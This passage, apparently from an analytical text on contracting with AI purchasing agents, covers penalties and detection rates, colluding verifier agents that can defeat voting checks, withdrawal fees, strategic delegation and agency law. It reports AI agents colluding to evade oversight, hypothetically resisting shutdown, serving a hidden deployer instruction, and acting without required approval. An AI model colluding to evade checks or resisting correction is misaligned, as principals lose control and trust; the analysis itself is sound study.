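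But collecting the penalty may be expensive. If the firm would have to spend $600 to enforce an $870 penalty, it would net only $270 and might settle for $300. An agency that expects this treats the penalty as $300. At the usual rates, that deters gains of up to $69, well short of the $200 on offer. Raising the penalty helps here, unlike in the car loan, because a firm that stands to net several thousand dollars won't settle for $300.

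The firm may also be tempted to skip the $100 review once the agent has bought the laptops. It could guard against both temptations by giving an outsider the power to choose which transcripts to review and to confirm the penalty. A firm that hires agents every month has a further reason to be strict, since other agencies may hear how it treated this one.

### Agents that collude

Collusion can change both the gain and the detection rate. If k parties falsify one record together and share a single gain, *ECO/CPO-DAG* calculates that each needs to face only 1/k of the usual penalty. The paper warns that collusion is harder to deter when the parties also cover for one another, which lowers p. In the laptop purchase, the agency might persuade the marketplace to delete its copy of an incriminating message. If p fell from 0.25 to 0.05 and q stayed at 0.02, the penalty would have to rise from $870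 to $6,667.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, include collusion in the deterrence condition itself. They propose a system in which agents with different owners would take on work through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Each agent deposits a stake and loses part of it if a check finds a fault. The system has three kinds of check. A program can compare a digital fingerprint of the output with the expected one, several agents can do the same task and vote, or a person can review the work. The paper gives these chances of detecting an attack:

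| Attack | Fingerprint | Vote, two of three | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Correct format but altered meaning | about 0 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Wasting computing resources | about 0 | about 0 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Working too slowly | about 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 or more |

These figures are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a running system. A hint about the deadline would belong with the altered meanings.

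For the vote, let k be the number of agents checking the work, c the number that collude, t the number of votes needed, and d the chance that one honest checker notices the fault. The chance of detection is then

1 − (1 − d)^(k − c) if k − c ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

With three checkers, two votes needed and d = 0.5, this is 0.875 if nobody colludes and 0.75 if one checker does. If two collude, they control the vote and detection drops to zero. Ruan and Zhang assume that each checker is willing to collude with probability 0.12, which makes the average chance of detection 0.805. The condition for deterrence is

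stake > g/(0.805 × 0.33),

because an agent that fails the check loses only a third of its stake. If one agent could steal the full value of a $100,000 job, it would have to deposit $376,259.

This average applies only to an agent that doesn't know who will check its work. In the most dangerous case, two colluders know that they hold two of the three votes, so they face no chance of detection and no stake can deter them. A principal who relied on this condition would therefore have to pick the checkers at random and keep their identities secret until they had voted.

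The formula also counts a fault as detected if a single honest checker notices it, which seems inconsistent with a majority vote. If two had to notice it, the average would fall to 0.41 and the stake would rise to about $738,000. Ruan and Zhang do consider checkers that make the same mistakes, a known weakness of panels of AI judges. If the checkers' errors were perfectly correlated, the average would be 0.48 and the stake $631,145. Five checkers with independent errors would raise the average to 0.934 and reduce the stake to $324,293, but the checks would cost 1.67 times as much.

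The condition has no term for false alarms either. Ruan and Zhang include the cost to an honest agent of tying up its stake, which is about $103 for a one-day job if capital costs 10 per cent a year. If the vote also wrongly penalised one honest agent in a hundred, each honest agent would lose an average of about $1,250 a job, twelve times as much. They also acknowledge that the values behind the 0.12 are "not empirically derived", and calculate that the stakes in their low-cost prototype would deter only thefts worth less than ten cents.

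Large conspiracies may also be easier to discover. *TEE-BFT* (2025), which analyses collusion among providers of computing services, assumes that each member of a coalition has an independent chance r of exposing it. The chance of detecting a coalition of m members is then 1 − (1 − r)^m. If r is 0.1, this is 19 per cent for two members and 41 per cent for five. Part of that risk comes before the fraud, because the organisers have to approach people who might report them. It seems plausible that each extra colluder adds both a vote and another person or log that could expose the scheme. Which effect is larger depends on whether anyone outside the coalition can see the evidence.

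### Choosing the checks and the penalty together

Checks cost money, so the firm has to choose p and F together. Becker sets this up as a problem of minimising total loss:

loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O.

O is the number of offences, D the net harm they cause, C the cost of catching offenders and f the punishment. The last term is what the punishments cost society. For fines, b is about zero, because somebody receives the money. For prison, b is above 1, because the public also pays for guards and buildings. Under the formula, it can be best to leave some offences undeterred, if preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

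The firm can turn this into a procedure:

1. Estimate the largest gain that a breach could bring the agency, including payments from sellers and savings on cheaper models. Subtract anything that the agency would lose by breaching even if the firm never noticed, such as its commission.
2. Work out the most that the firm could really collect, L, after allowing for the agency's assets, the cost of collection and any limit that a court would impose.
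3. Test each available review on transcripts with known breaches and on transcripts without any. This gives the share of breaches it finds, P, and the share of faithful transcripts it wrongly reports, Q.
4. Set the penalty at L and review a random share s = g/[(P − Q)L] of purchases. Add a margin, since every number in the formula is an estimate.
5. Compare the cost with the harm. Suppose one agency in ten would leak if it faced no penalty, and a leak costs the firm $3,000. Deterrence is then worth up to $300 a purchase. If a leak costs only $400, it is worth no more than $40.
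6. Lower the penalty and review more often if the agency demands a lot of extra pay for the risk, or if the people who confirm breaches hesitate over the amount.

For the $200 leak and the $100 reviewer who finds half of all leaks and wrongly reports 4 per cent of faithful transcripts, step 4 gives:

| Most the firm can collect | Share of purchases to review | p | q | Review cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
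| $435 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.04 | $100 |
| $500 | 87% | 0.435 | 0.035 | $87 |
| $870 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | $50 |
| $5,000 | 8.7% | 0.043 | 0.003 | $9 |

With a limit of $500, p has to reach 0.435 rather than the 0.42 calculated earlier, because reading more transcripts also produces more false alarms. A faithful agency loses an average of $17 in every row.

A better reviewer may be worth twice the price. Suppose one charges $200, finds 90 per cent of leaks and wrongly reports 1 per cent of faithful transcripts. If the firm can collect $870, it has to review only 26 per cent of purchases, at an average cost of $52. That is almost the same as before, but the average loss to a faithful agency falls from $17 to about $2. The better reviewer also makes deterrence possible when the firm can collect as little as $225, while with the cheaper one the firm must be able to collect at least $435. If step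 4 gives a share above 100 per cent even with the best reviewer available, no penalty that the firm can collect will deter the breach. The firm then has to reduce the temptation or remove the agent's ability to commit the breach.

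## Penalties for open withdrawal, and contracts that rivals can see

Letting the agency leave a contract can reduce its temptation to breach. Under a binding contract, an agency that finds better work after signing can either turn it down or neglect the firm's order and hope nobody notices. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed a contract that either side may leave by paying the other a sum fixed in advance. They called it a leveled commitment contract, because the size of the fee sets how firmly each side is bound.

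A withdrawal fee lets each party decide for itself whether to leave, without proving why. Nobody has to detect the withdrawal either, because the party that leaves announces it. The parties could instead list every event that would change their obligations, but they can't foresee every event, the list grows quickly as events combine, and a party may lie about an event that only it sees.

Suppose a contractor expects a $30 profit from a job, and the buyer expects the job to be worth $20 more than its price. The contractor then gets another offer and has time for only one job. With a withdrawal fee of $20, the contractor leaves only if the other job would earn it a profit of more than $50. That is exactly when leaving increases the combined gain of the contractor and the buyer, since the original job was worth $50 to them together.

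If the fee were only $5, the contractor would leave for an offer worth $36. It would gain $1 and the buyer would lose $15. If the fee were $60, the contractor would turn down an offer worth $80, although leaving would have added $30 to the total. The table shows the averages if the other offer is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 and the buyer has no alternative:

| Withdrawal fee | Chance that the contractor leaves | Contractor's average profit | Buyer's average gain | Total |
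|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 70% | $54.50 | $6.00 | $60.50 |
| $20 | 50% | $42.50 | $20.00 | $62.50 |
| $40 | 30% | $34.50 | $26.00 | $60.50 |
| $70 or more | 0% | $30.00 | $20.00 | $50.00 |

The last row amounts to a binding contract. A $20 fee produces the highest total, but the contractor gets all of the improvement. The buyer and contractor can share it by cutting the price by $5 and raising the fee to $25, which gives the contractor $37.50 and the buyer $25.

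### Waiting for the other side to leave

Withdrawal is more complicated when both sides may find a better offer. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001), a client and a contractor each learn their own best outside offer after signing, but not the other's. In one version, the contractor must say first whether it is leaving, and it pays a fee if it does. If it stays and the client leaves, the contractor is free anyway and collects the client's fee, which gives it a reason to stay and wait for the client's decision.

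Write ρ for the price, x for the contractor's outside offer, and W₁ and W₂ for the fees that the contractor and the client would pay. Let λ be the chance that the client leaves if the contractor stays. The contractor leaves if

x − W₁ > λ(x + W₂) + (1 − λ)ρ,

which is the same as

x > ρ + (W₁ + λW₂)/(1 − λ).

The client decides last and has nobody to wait for. It leaves whenever its outside price plus its fee is below ρ.

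In the paper's example, the client's price for getting the job done elsewhere is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the contractor's outside offer anywhere from 0 to 110. No binding contract can suit both, because the client expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractor expects to earn 55. A contract could instead set the price at 52.5 and let either side withdraw for a fee, 30 for the client and 20 for the contractor. The client leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, so λ, the probability that it leaves, is 0.225. A contractor that ignored this probability would leave for any offer above 72.5, but one that takes it into account leaves only for an offer above 87. Even so, the client now expects to pay about 45.8 and the contractor expects to earn about 61.7, so both gain from signing.

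Waiting keeps a contractor with an offer of 80 in a job that it would gladly pay 20 to leave, and it preserves some contracts that both sides would be better off without. Sandholm and Lesser nevertheless prove that a leveled contract can often improve on a binding one for both sides. This holds whenever the client has some chance of finding a price below the contractor's average outside offer and the contractor's offers have an upper limit. In their proof, only the client can leave. They set its fee for leaving so that the contractor earns the same on average whether the client stays or goes, then raise the price slightly. The contractor gains the increase either way, and the client gains more from the right to leave than it loses to the increase.

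The gain can disappear if the other party has no alternative after a withdrawal. In another version, the contractor must turn down its only outside offer before the client learns whether a cheaper offer is available. If the contractor then has nothing to fall back on, no withdrawal fee can improve on a binding contract. An agency that has turned away other clients for the laptop order could be in that position if the firm cancels.

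One practical difficulty is that each side wants to announce its decision last. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides encrypt their decisions and release the keys only after each has received the other's message. In 2001, they reported that Mitsubishi had applied such contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

### Who should set the fee

The best withdrawal fee depends on what each side might be offered later. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods for computing the best price and fees, but the probabilities they require may be unknown in practice. Designers of earlier systems usually set the fee themselves, as a flat sum or a share of the price.

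An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, compared these rules with letting the parties set the fee along with the price. They simulated markets with 2 to 20 owners of tasks and 2 to 20 workers who could do the tasks more cheaply. In each round, one owner proposed terms and one worker accepted or rejected them. Some agents looked only at their immediate gain, while others estimated what they might be offered later. The table gives the total cost of all the tasks as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so lower is better:

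| How the fee was set | Short-sighted agents | Agents that looked ahead | A random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed with the price | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.78 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 | 3.17 |
| 10% of the price | 3.36 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| No fee | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.78 |
| Flat fee of 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| Flat fee of 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 | 3.26 |
| Flat fee of 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 | 3.36 |

When withdrawal fees were proposed along with the price, costs were 12 to 15 per cent lower than under the best imposed rule. Having no fee was worst and led to four times as many withdrawals as a fee of 10. A flat fee of 40 did worse than a fee of 20, presumably because agents got stuck with their first contract.

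The first column is weaker evidence for negotiation than it seems, because the improvement there came from a better formula. Short-sighted owners took the fee from a formula that made it high when the price was low, and short-sighted workers ignored the fee when they accepted. The agents that looked ahead considered the fee, so their result is better evidence that the parties should choose it themselves. The study didn't test a fee calculated separately for each contract, which might have done better still.

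For the laptop purchase, the firm and the agency could use the firm's loss from a withdrawal as a starting point for the fee. This loss probably grows as the deadline approaches, so the fee should rise too. Sandholm and Lesser also recommend fees that increase over time, but to stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining contracts.

### Leaving openly or breaching in secret

Sandholm and Lesser consider only withdrawals that the other side knows about. But an agency that wants to leave can also pretend to stay. Suppose it expects a profit of $100 from the laptop purchase, and another client then offers an urgent job worth $400 that needs all its staff. It could withdraw, pay the fee W and earn 400 − W. Or it could take both jobs and let a cheap model negotiate for the laptops unsupervised, in breach of the contract. It would then expect to earn 500 − pF, where p is the detection rate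 and F the penalty, as in the condition for deterrence.

The agency prefers to leave openly if

pF > W + 100.

The expected penalty for a secret breach therefore has to exceed the withdrawal fee plus whatever the agency earns by pretending to stay. If the firm catches a quarter of such breaches and charges $870, the expected penalty is about $218, so the withdrawal fee has to be below $118. At a fee of $100, the agency leaves and makes $300, compared with about $282 from cheating. Raising the fee to $200 to make the agency more reliable would reduce what it makes by leaving to $200, so it would cheat instead.

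If a withdrawal costs the firm $250, the fee should ideally be $250, but the penalty for a secret breach then has to exceed $1,400. A firm that can't collect that much has to check more purchases or accept a lower withdrawal fee.

Paying to leave shouldn't excuse anything the agency did before it left. Otherwise, an agency could sell the delivery date for $200, pay $100 to withdraw and keep the difference. The agency must also keep the ceiling and the deadline secret after the contract ends, because it still has both in its files.

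### Making a tactic credible to the seller

A penalty in the agency's contract can also change how the seller behaves. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described how a buyer could convince a seller that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

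Schelling pointed out that a bargaining agent can have the same effect if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. His example is a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Economists call this use of an agent strategic delegation.

Suppose the laptops are worth exactly $950 each to the firm, the seller would accept $870, and both sides know this. If they would normally split the difference, the price is $910. Now the firm adds a clause that penalises the agency for any price above $880. If the agency earns $617 for a completed purchase, any penalty above $617 makes it prefer no deal to a deal at $881. The seller gains more from selling at $880 than from not selling, so it gives in. But this depends on what the seller knows and on whether anyone can change the clause:

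| Terms of the agency's contract | Outcome | Firm's gain on 100 laptops | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty linked to the price | $910 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Penalty above $880, visible to the seller and impossible to change | $880 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| The same penalty, but the seller doesn't know of it and insists on $910 | No deal | $0 | $0 |
| The same penalty, visible, but the firm can waive it | $910 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

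The firm can detect this breach from the invoice, so it doesn't need a large penalty to make up for breaches it misses. But the seller would gain $7,000 if the price rose from $880 to $950, so the firm might still need a large penalty to outweigh a secret payment from the seller.

The tactic can also lose the firm a profitable deal. If the seller's true minimum is $890, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one at $900. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, study the reverse case, in which a seller hires someone to sell for her and pays commission only above a minimum price. The contract is public and nobody can renegotiate it. In one numerical example, the minimum price raised the seller's expected payoff by more than 65 per cent, but the two sides failed to agree 39 per cent of the time, and about 16 per cent of the total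 gains from trade were lost.

Cai and Cont argue that American car dealers use a version of this. Dealers base a salesman's commission on the car's invoice price, which is higher than the dealer's real cost because manufacturers pay rebates. The salesman earns nothing by selling below the invoice price, even when the dealer would still make money. The laptop firm could do something similar without a penalty by paying commission only on savings below $880 and no fee at higher prices. An agency with costs to cover would then gain nothing from a worse deal.

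### When both sides can commit

The seller can use the same method. If its agent faces a penalty for going below $900 while the firm's agent can't go above $880, they will never agree. Schelling illustrates the danger with two bargainers who commit themselves by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them bound to incompatible positions.

Visible contracts can also help the two sides cooperate. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when all the contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the game between agents. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The equilibrium used in the paper requires every move to be in the agent's interest when the agent makes it. According to Cai and Cont, the result requires that every principal can hire an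 agent, nobody can renegotiate, and the agents have no hidden effort or information.

The result allows a range of outcomes, so it is a weak guide to who will gain most. The laptop price could be $880 or $940, since both are Pareto optimal. The example in Fershtman and colleagues is a market with two competing producers, whose cooperation could harm customers. Two laptop sellers who could see each other's contracts might likewise keep prices high.

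Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, gives a more definite prediction. In this model, both sides commit to their demands by creating a penalty for backing down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, and as the penalty becomes very high, they reach the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion. Other equilibria involve delay. So the firm shouldn't expect to keep its $3,000 advantage if the seller can commit just as easily.

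### Contracts that are secret or easy to rewrite

A secret clause has little use because the seller can't react to it. If the seller insists on $910 either way, the firm does better without the clause. The seller can work this out, so it has little reason to believe a firm that merely claims to have such a clause.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that this argument holds, and a secret contract can't change the equilibrium outcome, if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. Terms that the principal needs anyway, to motivate the agent or share risk, may then commit the agent as a side effect. A laptop seller that can't read the contract might still guess that the agency earns a commission on savings, because a firm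 that can't watch the agency bargain would probably pay one. The seller would then expect the agent to resist a higher price.

The parties can also rewrite a visible contract, which causes a different problem. In the laptop example, the seller only has to refuse $880. The firm can then waive the penalty, which the agency won't oppose, or insist on the clause and lose a deal that would be worth $4,000 at $910. Schelling saw the same weakness in the bet on the house. The third party wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer that party a modest sum to release the buyer.

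According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, contracts keep their strategic value if the parties renegotiate them before the contracts become common knowledge at the start of play. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, consider contracts that the principals announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. When the agents have private information, as in their model, some commitment can survive. As Cai and Cont explain, the announced contract then limits what the two sides can agree on later. How much this helps depends on how the agents' actions affect each other and the principals.

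The firm can make its clause harder to waive. It could promise the penalty to several outsiders, because bringing many people into the negotiation may cost too much, as Schelling notes. It could also rely on its reputation with other sellers, who would expect the same treatment if it waived the clause once.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with an irreversible instruction as a device that commits its principal. Software makes this commitment harder in one respect, because the firm can edit a purchasing agent's instructions in seconds and the seller knows it. The clause that lets the agent ask for approval above $920 also weakens the commitment, since it shows the seller that someone at the firm can authorise more. A firm that wants a credible limit has to give up some of that flexibility, or at least keep the approval clause out of the part of the contract it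 shows the seller.

A cheap right to withdraw also undermines the commitment. Raising the price from $880 to $910 is worth $3,000 to the seller. If the agency could withdraw for $100, the seller could secretly pay it $100 plus its lost profit to leave, then bargain with a firm that could no longer cite a penalty. The firm could bar withdrawals while an offer is open, or make the withdrawal fee as hard for the seller to cover as the penalty.

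## Who answers in law, and which penalties courts enforce

A penalty will deter the agency, or impress the seller, only if a court would make somebody pay it. A court can't make the purchasing agent pay, because a program owns no money and can't be sued. *Governing AI Agents* notes that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal or agent must be an individual, a government body or an organisation that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program is none of these. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that a program can't consent to work under a principal's control, and an agency relationship begins with that consent.

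Companies have an incentive to argue that their software is responsible for its own actions. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline refused to honour it and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the argument in 2024, but its rulings don't bind other courts. The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar position in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a draft statute offered to national legislators. Under Article 10, a company can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system.

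Some scholars would make programs legal persons once they are independent enough. Desai and Riedl object that companies would use this to limit their liability. An agency could set up each purchasing agent as a separate legal person with $50 in its account, so the firm could win a claim for $870 and collect only $50.

### Who can owe the money

Several companies stand behind the purchasing agent, and each could owe something to somebody:

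- **The agency** promised the firm faithful execution, so the firm would claim against it first. It may also be the firm's agent in the legal sense, if both sides agreed that it would act on the firm's behalf and under its control. If it only licenses software for the firm to run, it is an ordinary supplier, and the firm has little to rely on beyond the written terms. Desai and Riedl expect those terms to resemble current software terms, which disclaim perfect operation.
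- **The developer** of the language model usually has no contract with the firm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American product liability reaches everyone in the supply chain of a defective product, however careful they were. But American courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses, such as overpriced laptops. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to software placed on the market from December 2026, compensates only natural persons.
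- **The deployer** is the business that puts the agent to work, which could be the agency, a marketplace or the firm. If a court treats the agent's work as a service, it will usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care.
- **The principal** can be liable to outsiders. Suppose the purchasing agent shows one seller's confidential quote to another. The injured seller could accuse the firm of hiring carelessly or supervising carelessly. It could also argue that the firm is vicariously liable, meaning liable for the agency's wrong because of the relationship between them.

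Gabison and Xian note that hiring an independent contractor doesn't create vicarious liability, and that courts look at the contract and at how much control the principal exercised. If a firm directs its agent more closely, it can more easily show a breach of the tactic, but outsiders can also more easily hold the firm liable for what the agent does.

### Overpaying within the agent's authority

Suppose the agent buys the laptops at $915 each when another seller would have taken $880. The firm overpaid by $3,500, but the agent stayed below the ceiling and had actual authority to agree to the price. Actual authority covers what the principal's words and conduct permit, including anything the agent reasonably understands them to permit.

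That is why an assistant who is told to send a document overnight may choose the carrier. Desai and Riedl add that if the job is urgent, the assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion has to accept its reasonable decisions, even those the principal later regrets.

The firm therefore owes the seller the full $91,500. To recover any of it from the agency, the firm would have to show that the agency acted with less care and competence than agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. An agency that advertises expert negotiators has to meet a higher standard. The other sellers' quotes would be useful evidence, but one missed bargain may prove little.

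A court can ask what a human agent believed about its instructions, but Kolt notes that what a program believes is a difficult and controversial question. A court would presumably ask instead how a competent agency would have understood the firm's instructions, which is another reason to write them down precisely.

### Exceeding the agent's authority

Suppose the agent agrees to pay $970, above its $950 ceiling. It had no actual authority to do this, but the firm may still have to pay if the agent had apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did gives the other side good reason to believe that the agent has authority. If the firm let the agent negotiate from its purchasing account, the seller could reasonably assume that the agent could agree to an ordinary price.

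The firm would then pay $97,000 and seek the extra $2,000 from the agency. *AI Agents and the Law* gives an example of this rule, in which a human agent authorized to spend up to $100 on a delivery spends $150 and has to bear the $50 difference.

The result can depend on what the seller knows. A firm that shows the seller a hard limit to make its tactic credible also gives notice that the agent can't go higher. The seller could then hardly claim that it believed the agent had authority to pay $970. A limit that only the agency knows about doesn't affect the seller's rights.

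If the firm wants to hide its identity, the agency faces a different risk. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who doesn't know the principal's identity can hold the agent to the deal too, because the seller had no chance to check whether the principal could pay. With human agents, the principal must reimburse what the agent spends within its authority. An agency buying for an unnamed client would presumably want a written promise of reimbursement before it risks owing $95,000.

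Legislators have begun to write rules for orders that no human approved. Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text, the buyer and seller can agree on how to decide whose action it was. If they haven't, the action counts as that of the person who used the system, and a surprising outcome alone doesn't change this. An optional article makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A price of $970 meets neither condition, so the firm has to pay, but a price of $9,700 caused by a misplaced decimal point probably meets both.

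The UN text is only a model and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Businesses can get a similar result by contract now. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer clauses that a buyer and a seller could adopt, or that a marketplace could impose on both. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved this draft when they released it in May 2026. Under its basic clause, each business answers for its own system, and the parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions, and they would treat the $970 purchase differently:

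| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Does the firm have to pay $970? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the purposes or parameters in the contract with the seller | Yes, unless the firm wrote its ceiling into that contract |
| is one that the parties could not reasonably have expected | Probably, because $970 is an ordinary price |
| deviates from the parameters that the user set | No, because the firm set a ceiling of $950 |

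Most versions of the exception also require prompt notice. The last definition is risky for a seller, who can't see the buyer's settings and would never know whether a sale was final. The firm would face the same uncertainty if the seller used an agent too. Whichever definition the parties choose, the clause settles only whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss, so the firm still needs its contract with the agency to recover the $2,000.

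An older ruling shows how a court might deal with an obviously wrong price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules but is less useful for a language model, whose developer may not have known what it would offer.

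Consumers may get more protection. The European Law Institute's model rules, which are also only proposals, would limit when a digital assistant's actions bind the consumer using it, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*. Suppliers would have to let the consumer confirm or object to a purchase, or switch the automation off.

### Taking the seller's commission

In the last purchase, the agency secretly accepts 20 per cent of everything the seller gets above $870, and the agent settles at $950. That price is within the agent's authority, so the firm's complaint is about loyalty. In law, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job and may not profit from its position. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a human agent who buys widgets for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached this duty even if the principal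 was willing to pay $10,000.

The duty also covers gains that no clause mentions, because it is meant to spare the principal from listing every possible form of disloyalty. But an agency that only licenses software may not owe this duty, so the firm should have the agency accept it in the contract, along with the ban on payments from sellers.

The firm may also have rights against the seller. Under English law, a buyer whose agent took a secret commission can usually cancel the purchase. With three days left before the deadline, the firm might prefer to keep the laptops and claim the money.

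### Can a penalty on a company change a program?

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing an agent's duties will work on software. He divides them into ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom, and AI agents don't value either by default. Training an agent to care about money would create the conflict of interest that Oliver warned about. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, and the principal could then lose its simplest remedy, ending the agent's authority.

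Even if all of this is true, the $870 penalty still has a purpose, because it is aimed at the agency, which cares about money and can change the agent it supplies. Desai and Riedl think the real task is to make the companies behind AI agents responsible for their products. Kolt doesn't dispute this. He cites a similar point about corporations, which have no body to imprison, and includes liability among his principles for governing AI agents.

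The remaining disagreement is about how much a company can change. An agency that pays $870 whenever its agent hints at the deadline will try to fix the problem, but if every available model does the same, it can only charge more or leave the market. Gabison and Xian raise a related concern that when one agent coordinates others, holding only the coordinator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the agents below it. Making the agency liable for the whole chain partly avoids this.

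Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, rather than relying on penalties to control the program itself. Developers mostly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure. In their example, a user asks for a phonograph under $450 and the agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent has been helpful, but it has been disloyal if it chose the more expensive shop because the agent's supplier earns a commission there. They cite a report that one AI shopping service already receives a 20 per cent commission on sales.

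Desai and Riedl trace part of the problem to how a model ranks the instructions it receives. OpenAI's February 2025 specification gave the platform's instructions priority over the developer's, and the developer's priority over the user's. If a deployer secretly told an agent to favour one shop, the agent could follow that instruction over the buyer's. Desai and Riedl argue that such a program would legally be working for the deployer. They want developers to train agents to avoid conflicts of interest while still refusing harmful requests.

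The law of authority could also improve how agents are designed. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before any significant action, but a journalist reported that it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. But asking about everything would defeat the purpose of an agent. Desai and Riedl suggest research into when an agent should clarify its authority at the start and when it should ask for confirmation just before it acts.

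This is a good case for using the law as a design guide, but the firm can't enforce a design guide. Desai and Riedl call their approach soft law, meaning standards that no government directly enforces. The firm can make it binding by having the agency promise that the agent ranks offers only by the firm's criteria.

### What the firm could recover without a penalty clause

An agency that breaches its contract owes compensation even if the contract has no penalty clause. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2007), in *Agency Revisited*, argue that this rule achieves much of what economists usually attribute to incentive pay. In their model, the agent receives a fixed fee and must compensate the principal if the principal detects a breach of duty. This leads the agent to work as hard as it would if the principal could see everything, and to report its abilities honestly.

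Compensation deters the leak only if it is large enough. At the firm's usual detection and false-alarm rates, deterring the leak, which earns the agency $200, takes about $870. Ordinary damages are more than enough if revealing the deadline costs the firm $3,000 and the firm can prove it, but far too low if the leak costs $400. At these rates, damages deter only breaches that cost the firm at least 4.3 times what the agency gains.

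The firm may also be unable to prove its loss. It would have to show what the seller would have charged if the agent had kept the secret, and only the seller knows that. If the contract sets a fixed sum for the breach, the firm doesn't have to prove its loss, provided a court will enforce that sum.

### The rule against penalties

Courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce a sum that a contract makes payable on breach if they find it to be a penalty. The claimant can then recover only the damages it can prove. The two countries apply different tests for what counts as a penalty.

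For a century, English courts asked whether the sum due on breach was a genuine estimate of the loss. The Supreme Court replaced this test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). A clause is now a penalty only if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Deterring a breach can serve such an interest, but punishing the other side does not count as one. Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke the promise, and the court enforced terms that denied him later instalments of the price, worth tens of millions of dollars, and let the buyer take his remaining shares at a reduced price. In a case decided together with *Cavendish*, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing.

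American law still ties the agreed sum more closely to compensation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts call an acceptable sum liquidated damages and an unreasonably large one a penalty, even if the parties chose it carefully to deter a breach. California judges the sum by the circumstances when the parties signed, while courts elsewhere may refuse to enforce a large sum if the breach turns out to have caused no loss.

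The table applies these tests to four clauses the laptop firm might want. The answers are predictions, since a court would consider the whole contract and how the parties negotiated it.

| Clause | Firm's likely loss | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| $870 for revealing the delivery date | $3,000 | Enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| $870 for a raise of $21 instead of $20 | At most $100 | Doubtful | Probably a penalty |
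| $13,000 for revealing the delivery date | $3,000 | Uncertain | Probably a penalty |
| $31,300 for taking the seller's commission | $7,200 | Uncertain | Probably a penalty |

The $870 penalty for a leak passes both tests because it is well below the expected loss. But the firm calculated it by dividing what the agency could gain by the chance of catching it, and American courts don't accept that as a justification for a penalty. The contract should instead record how much a leak could cost the firm and why the loss would be hard to prove. If the firm had estimated the loss at $400, an American court might well refuse to enforce the $870 penalty.

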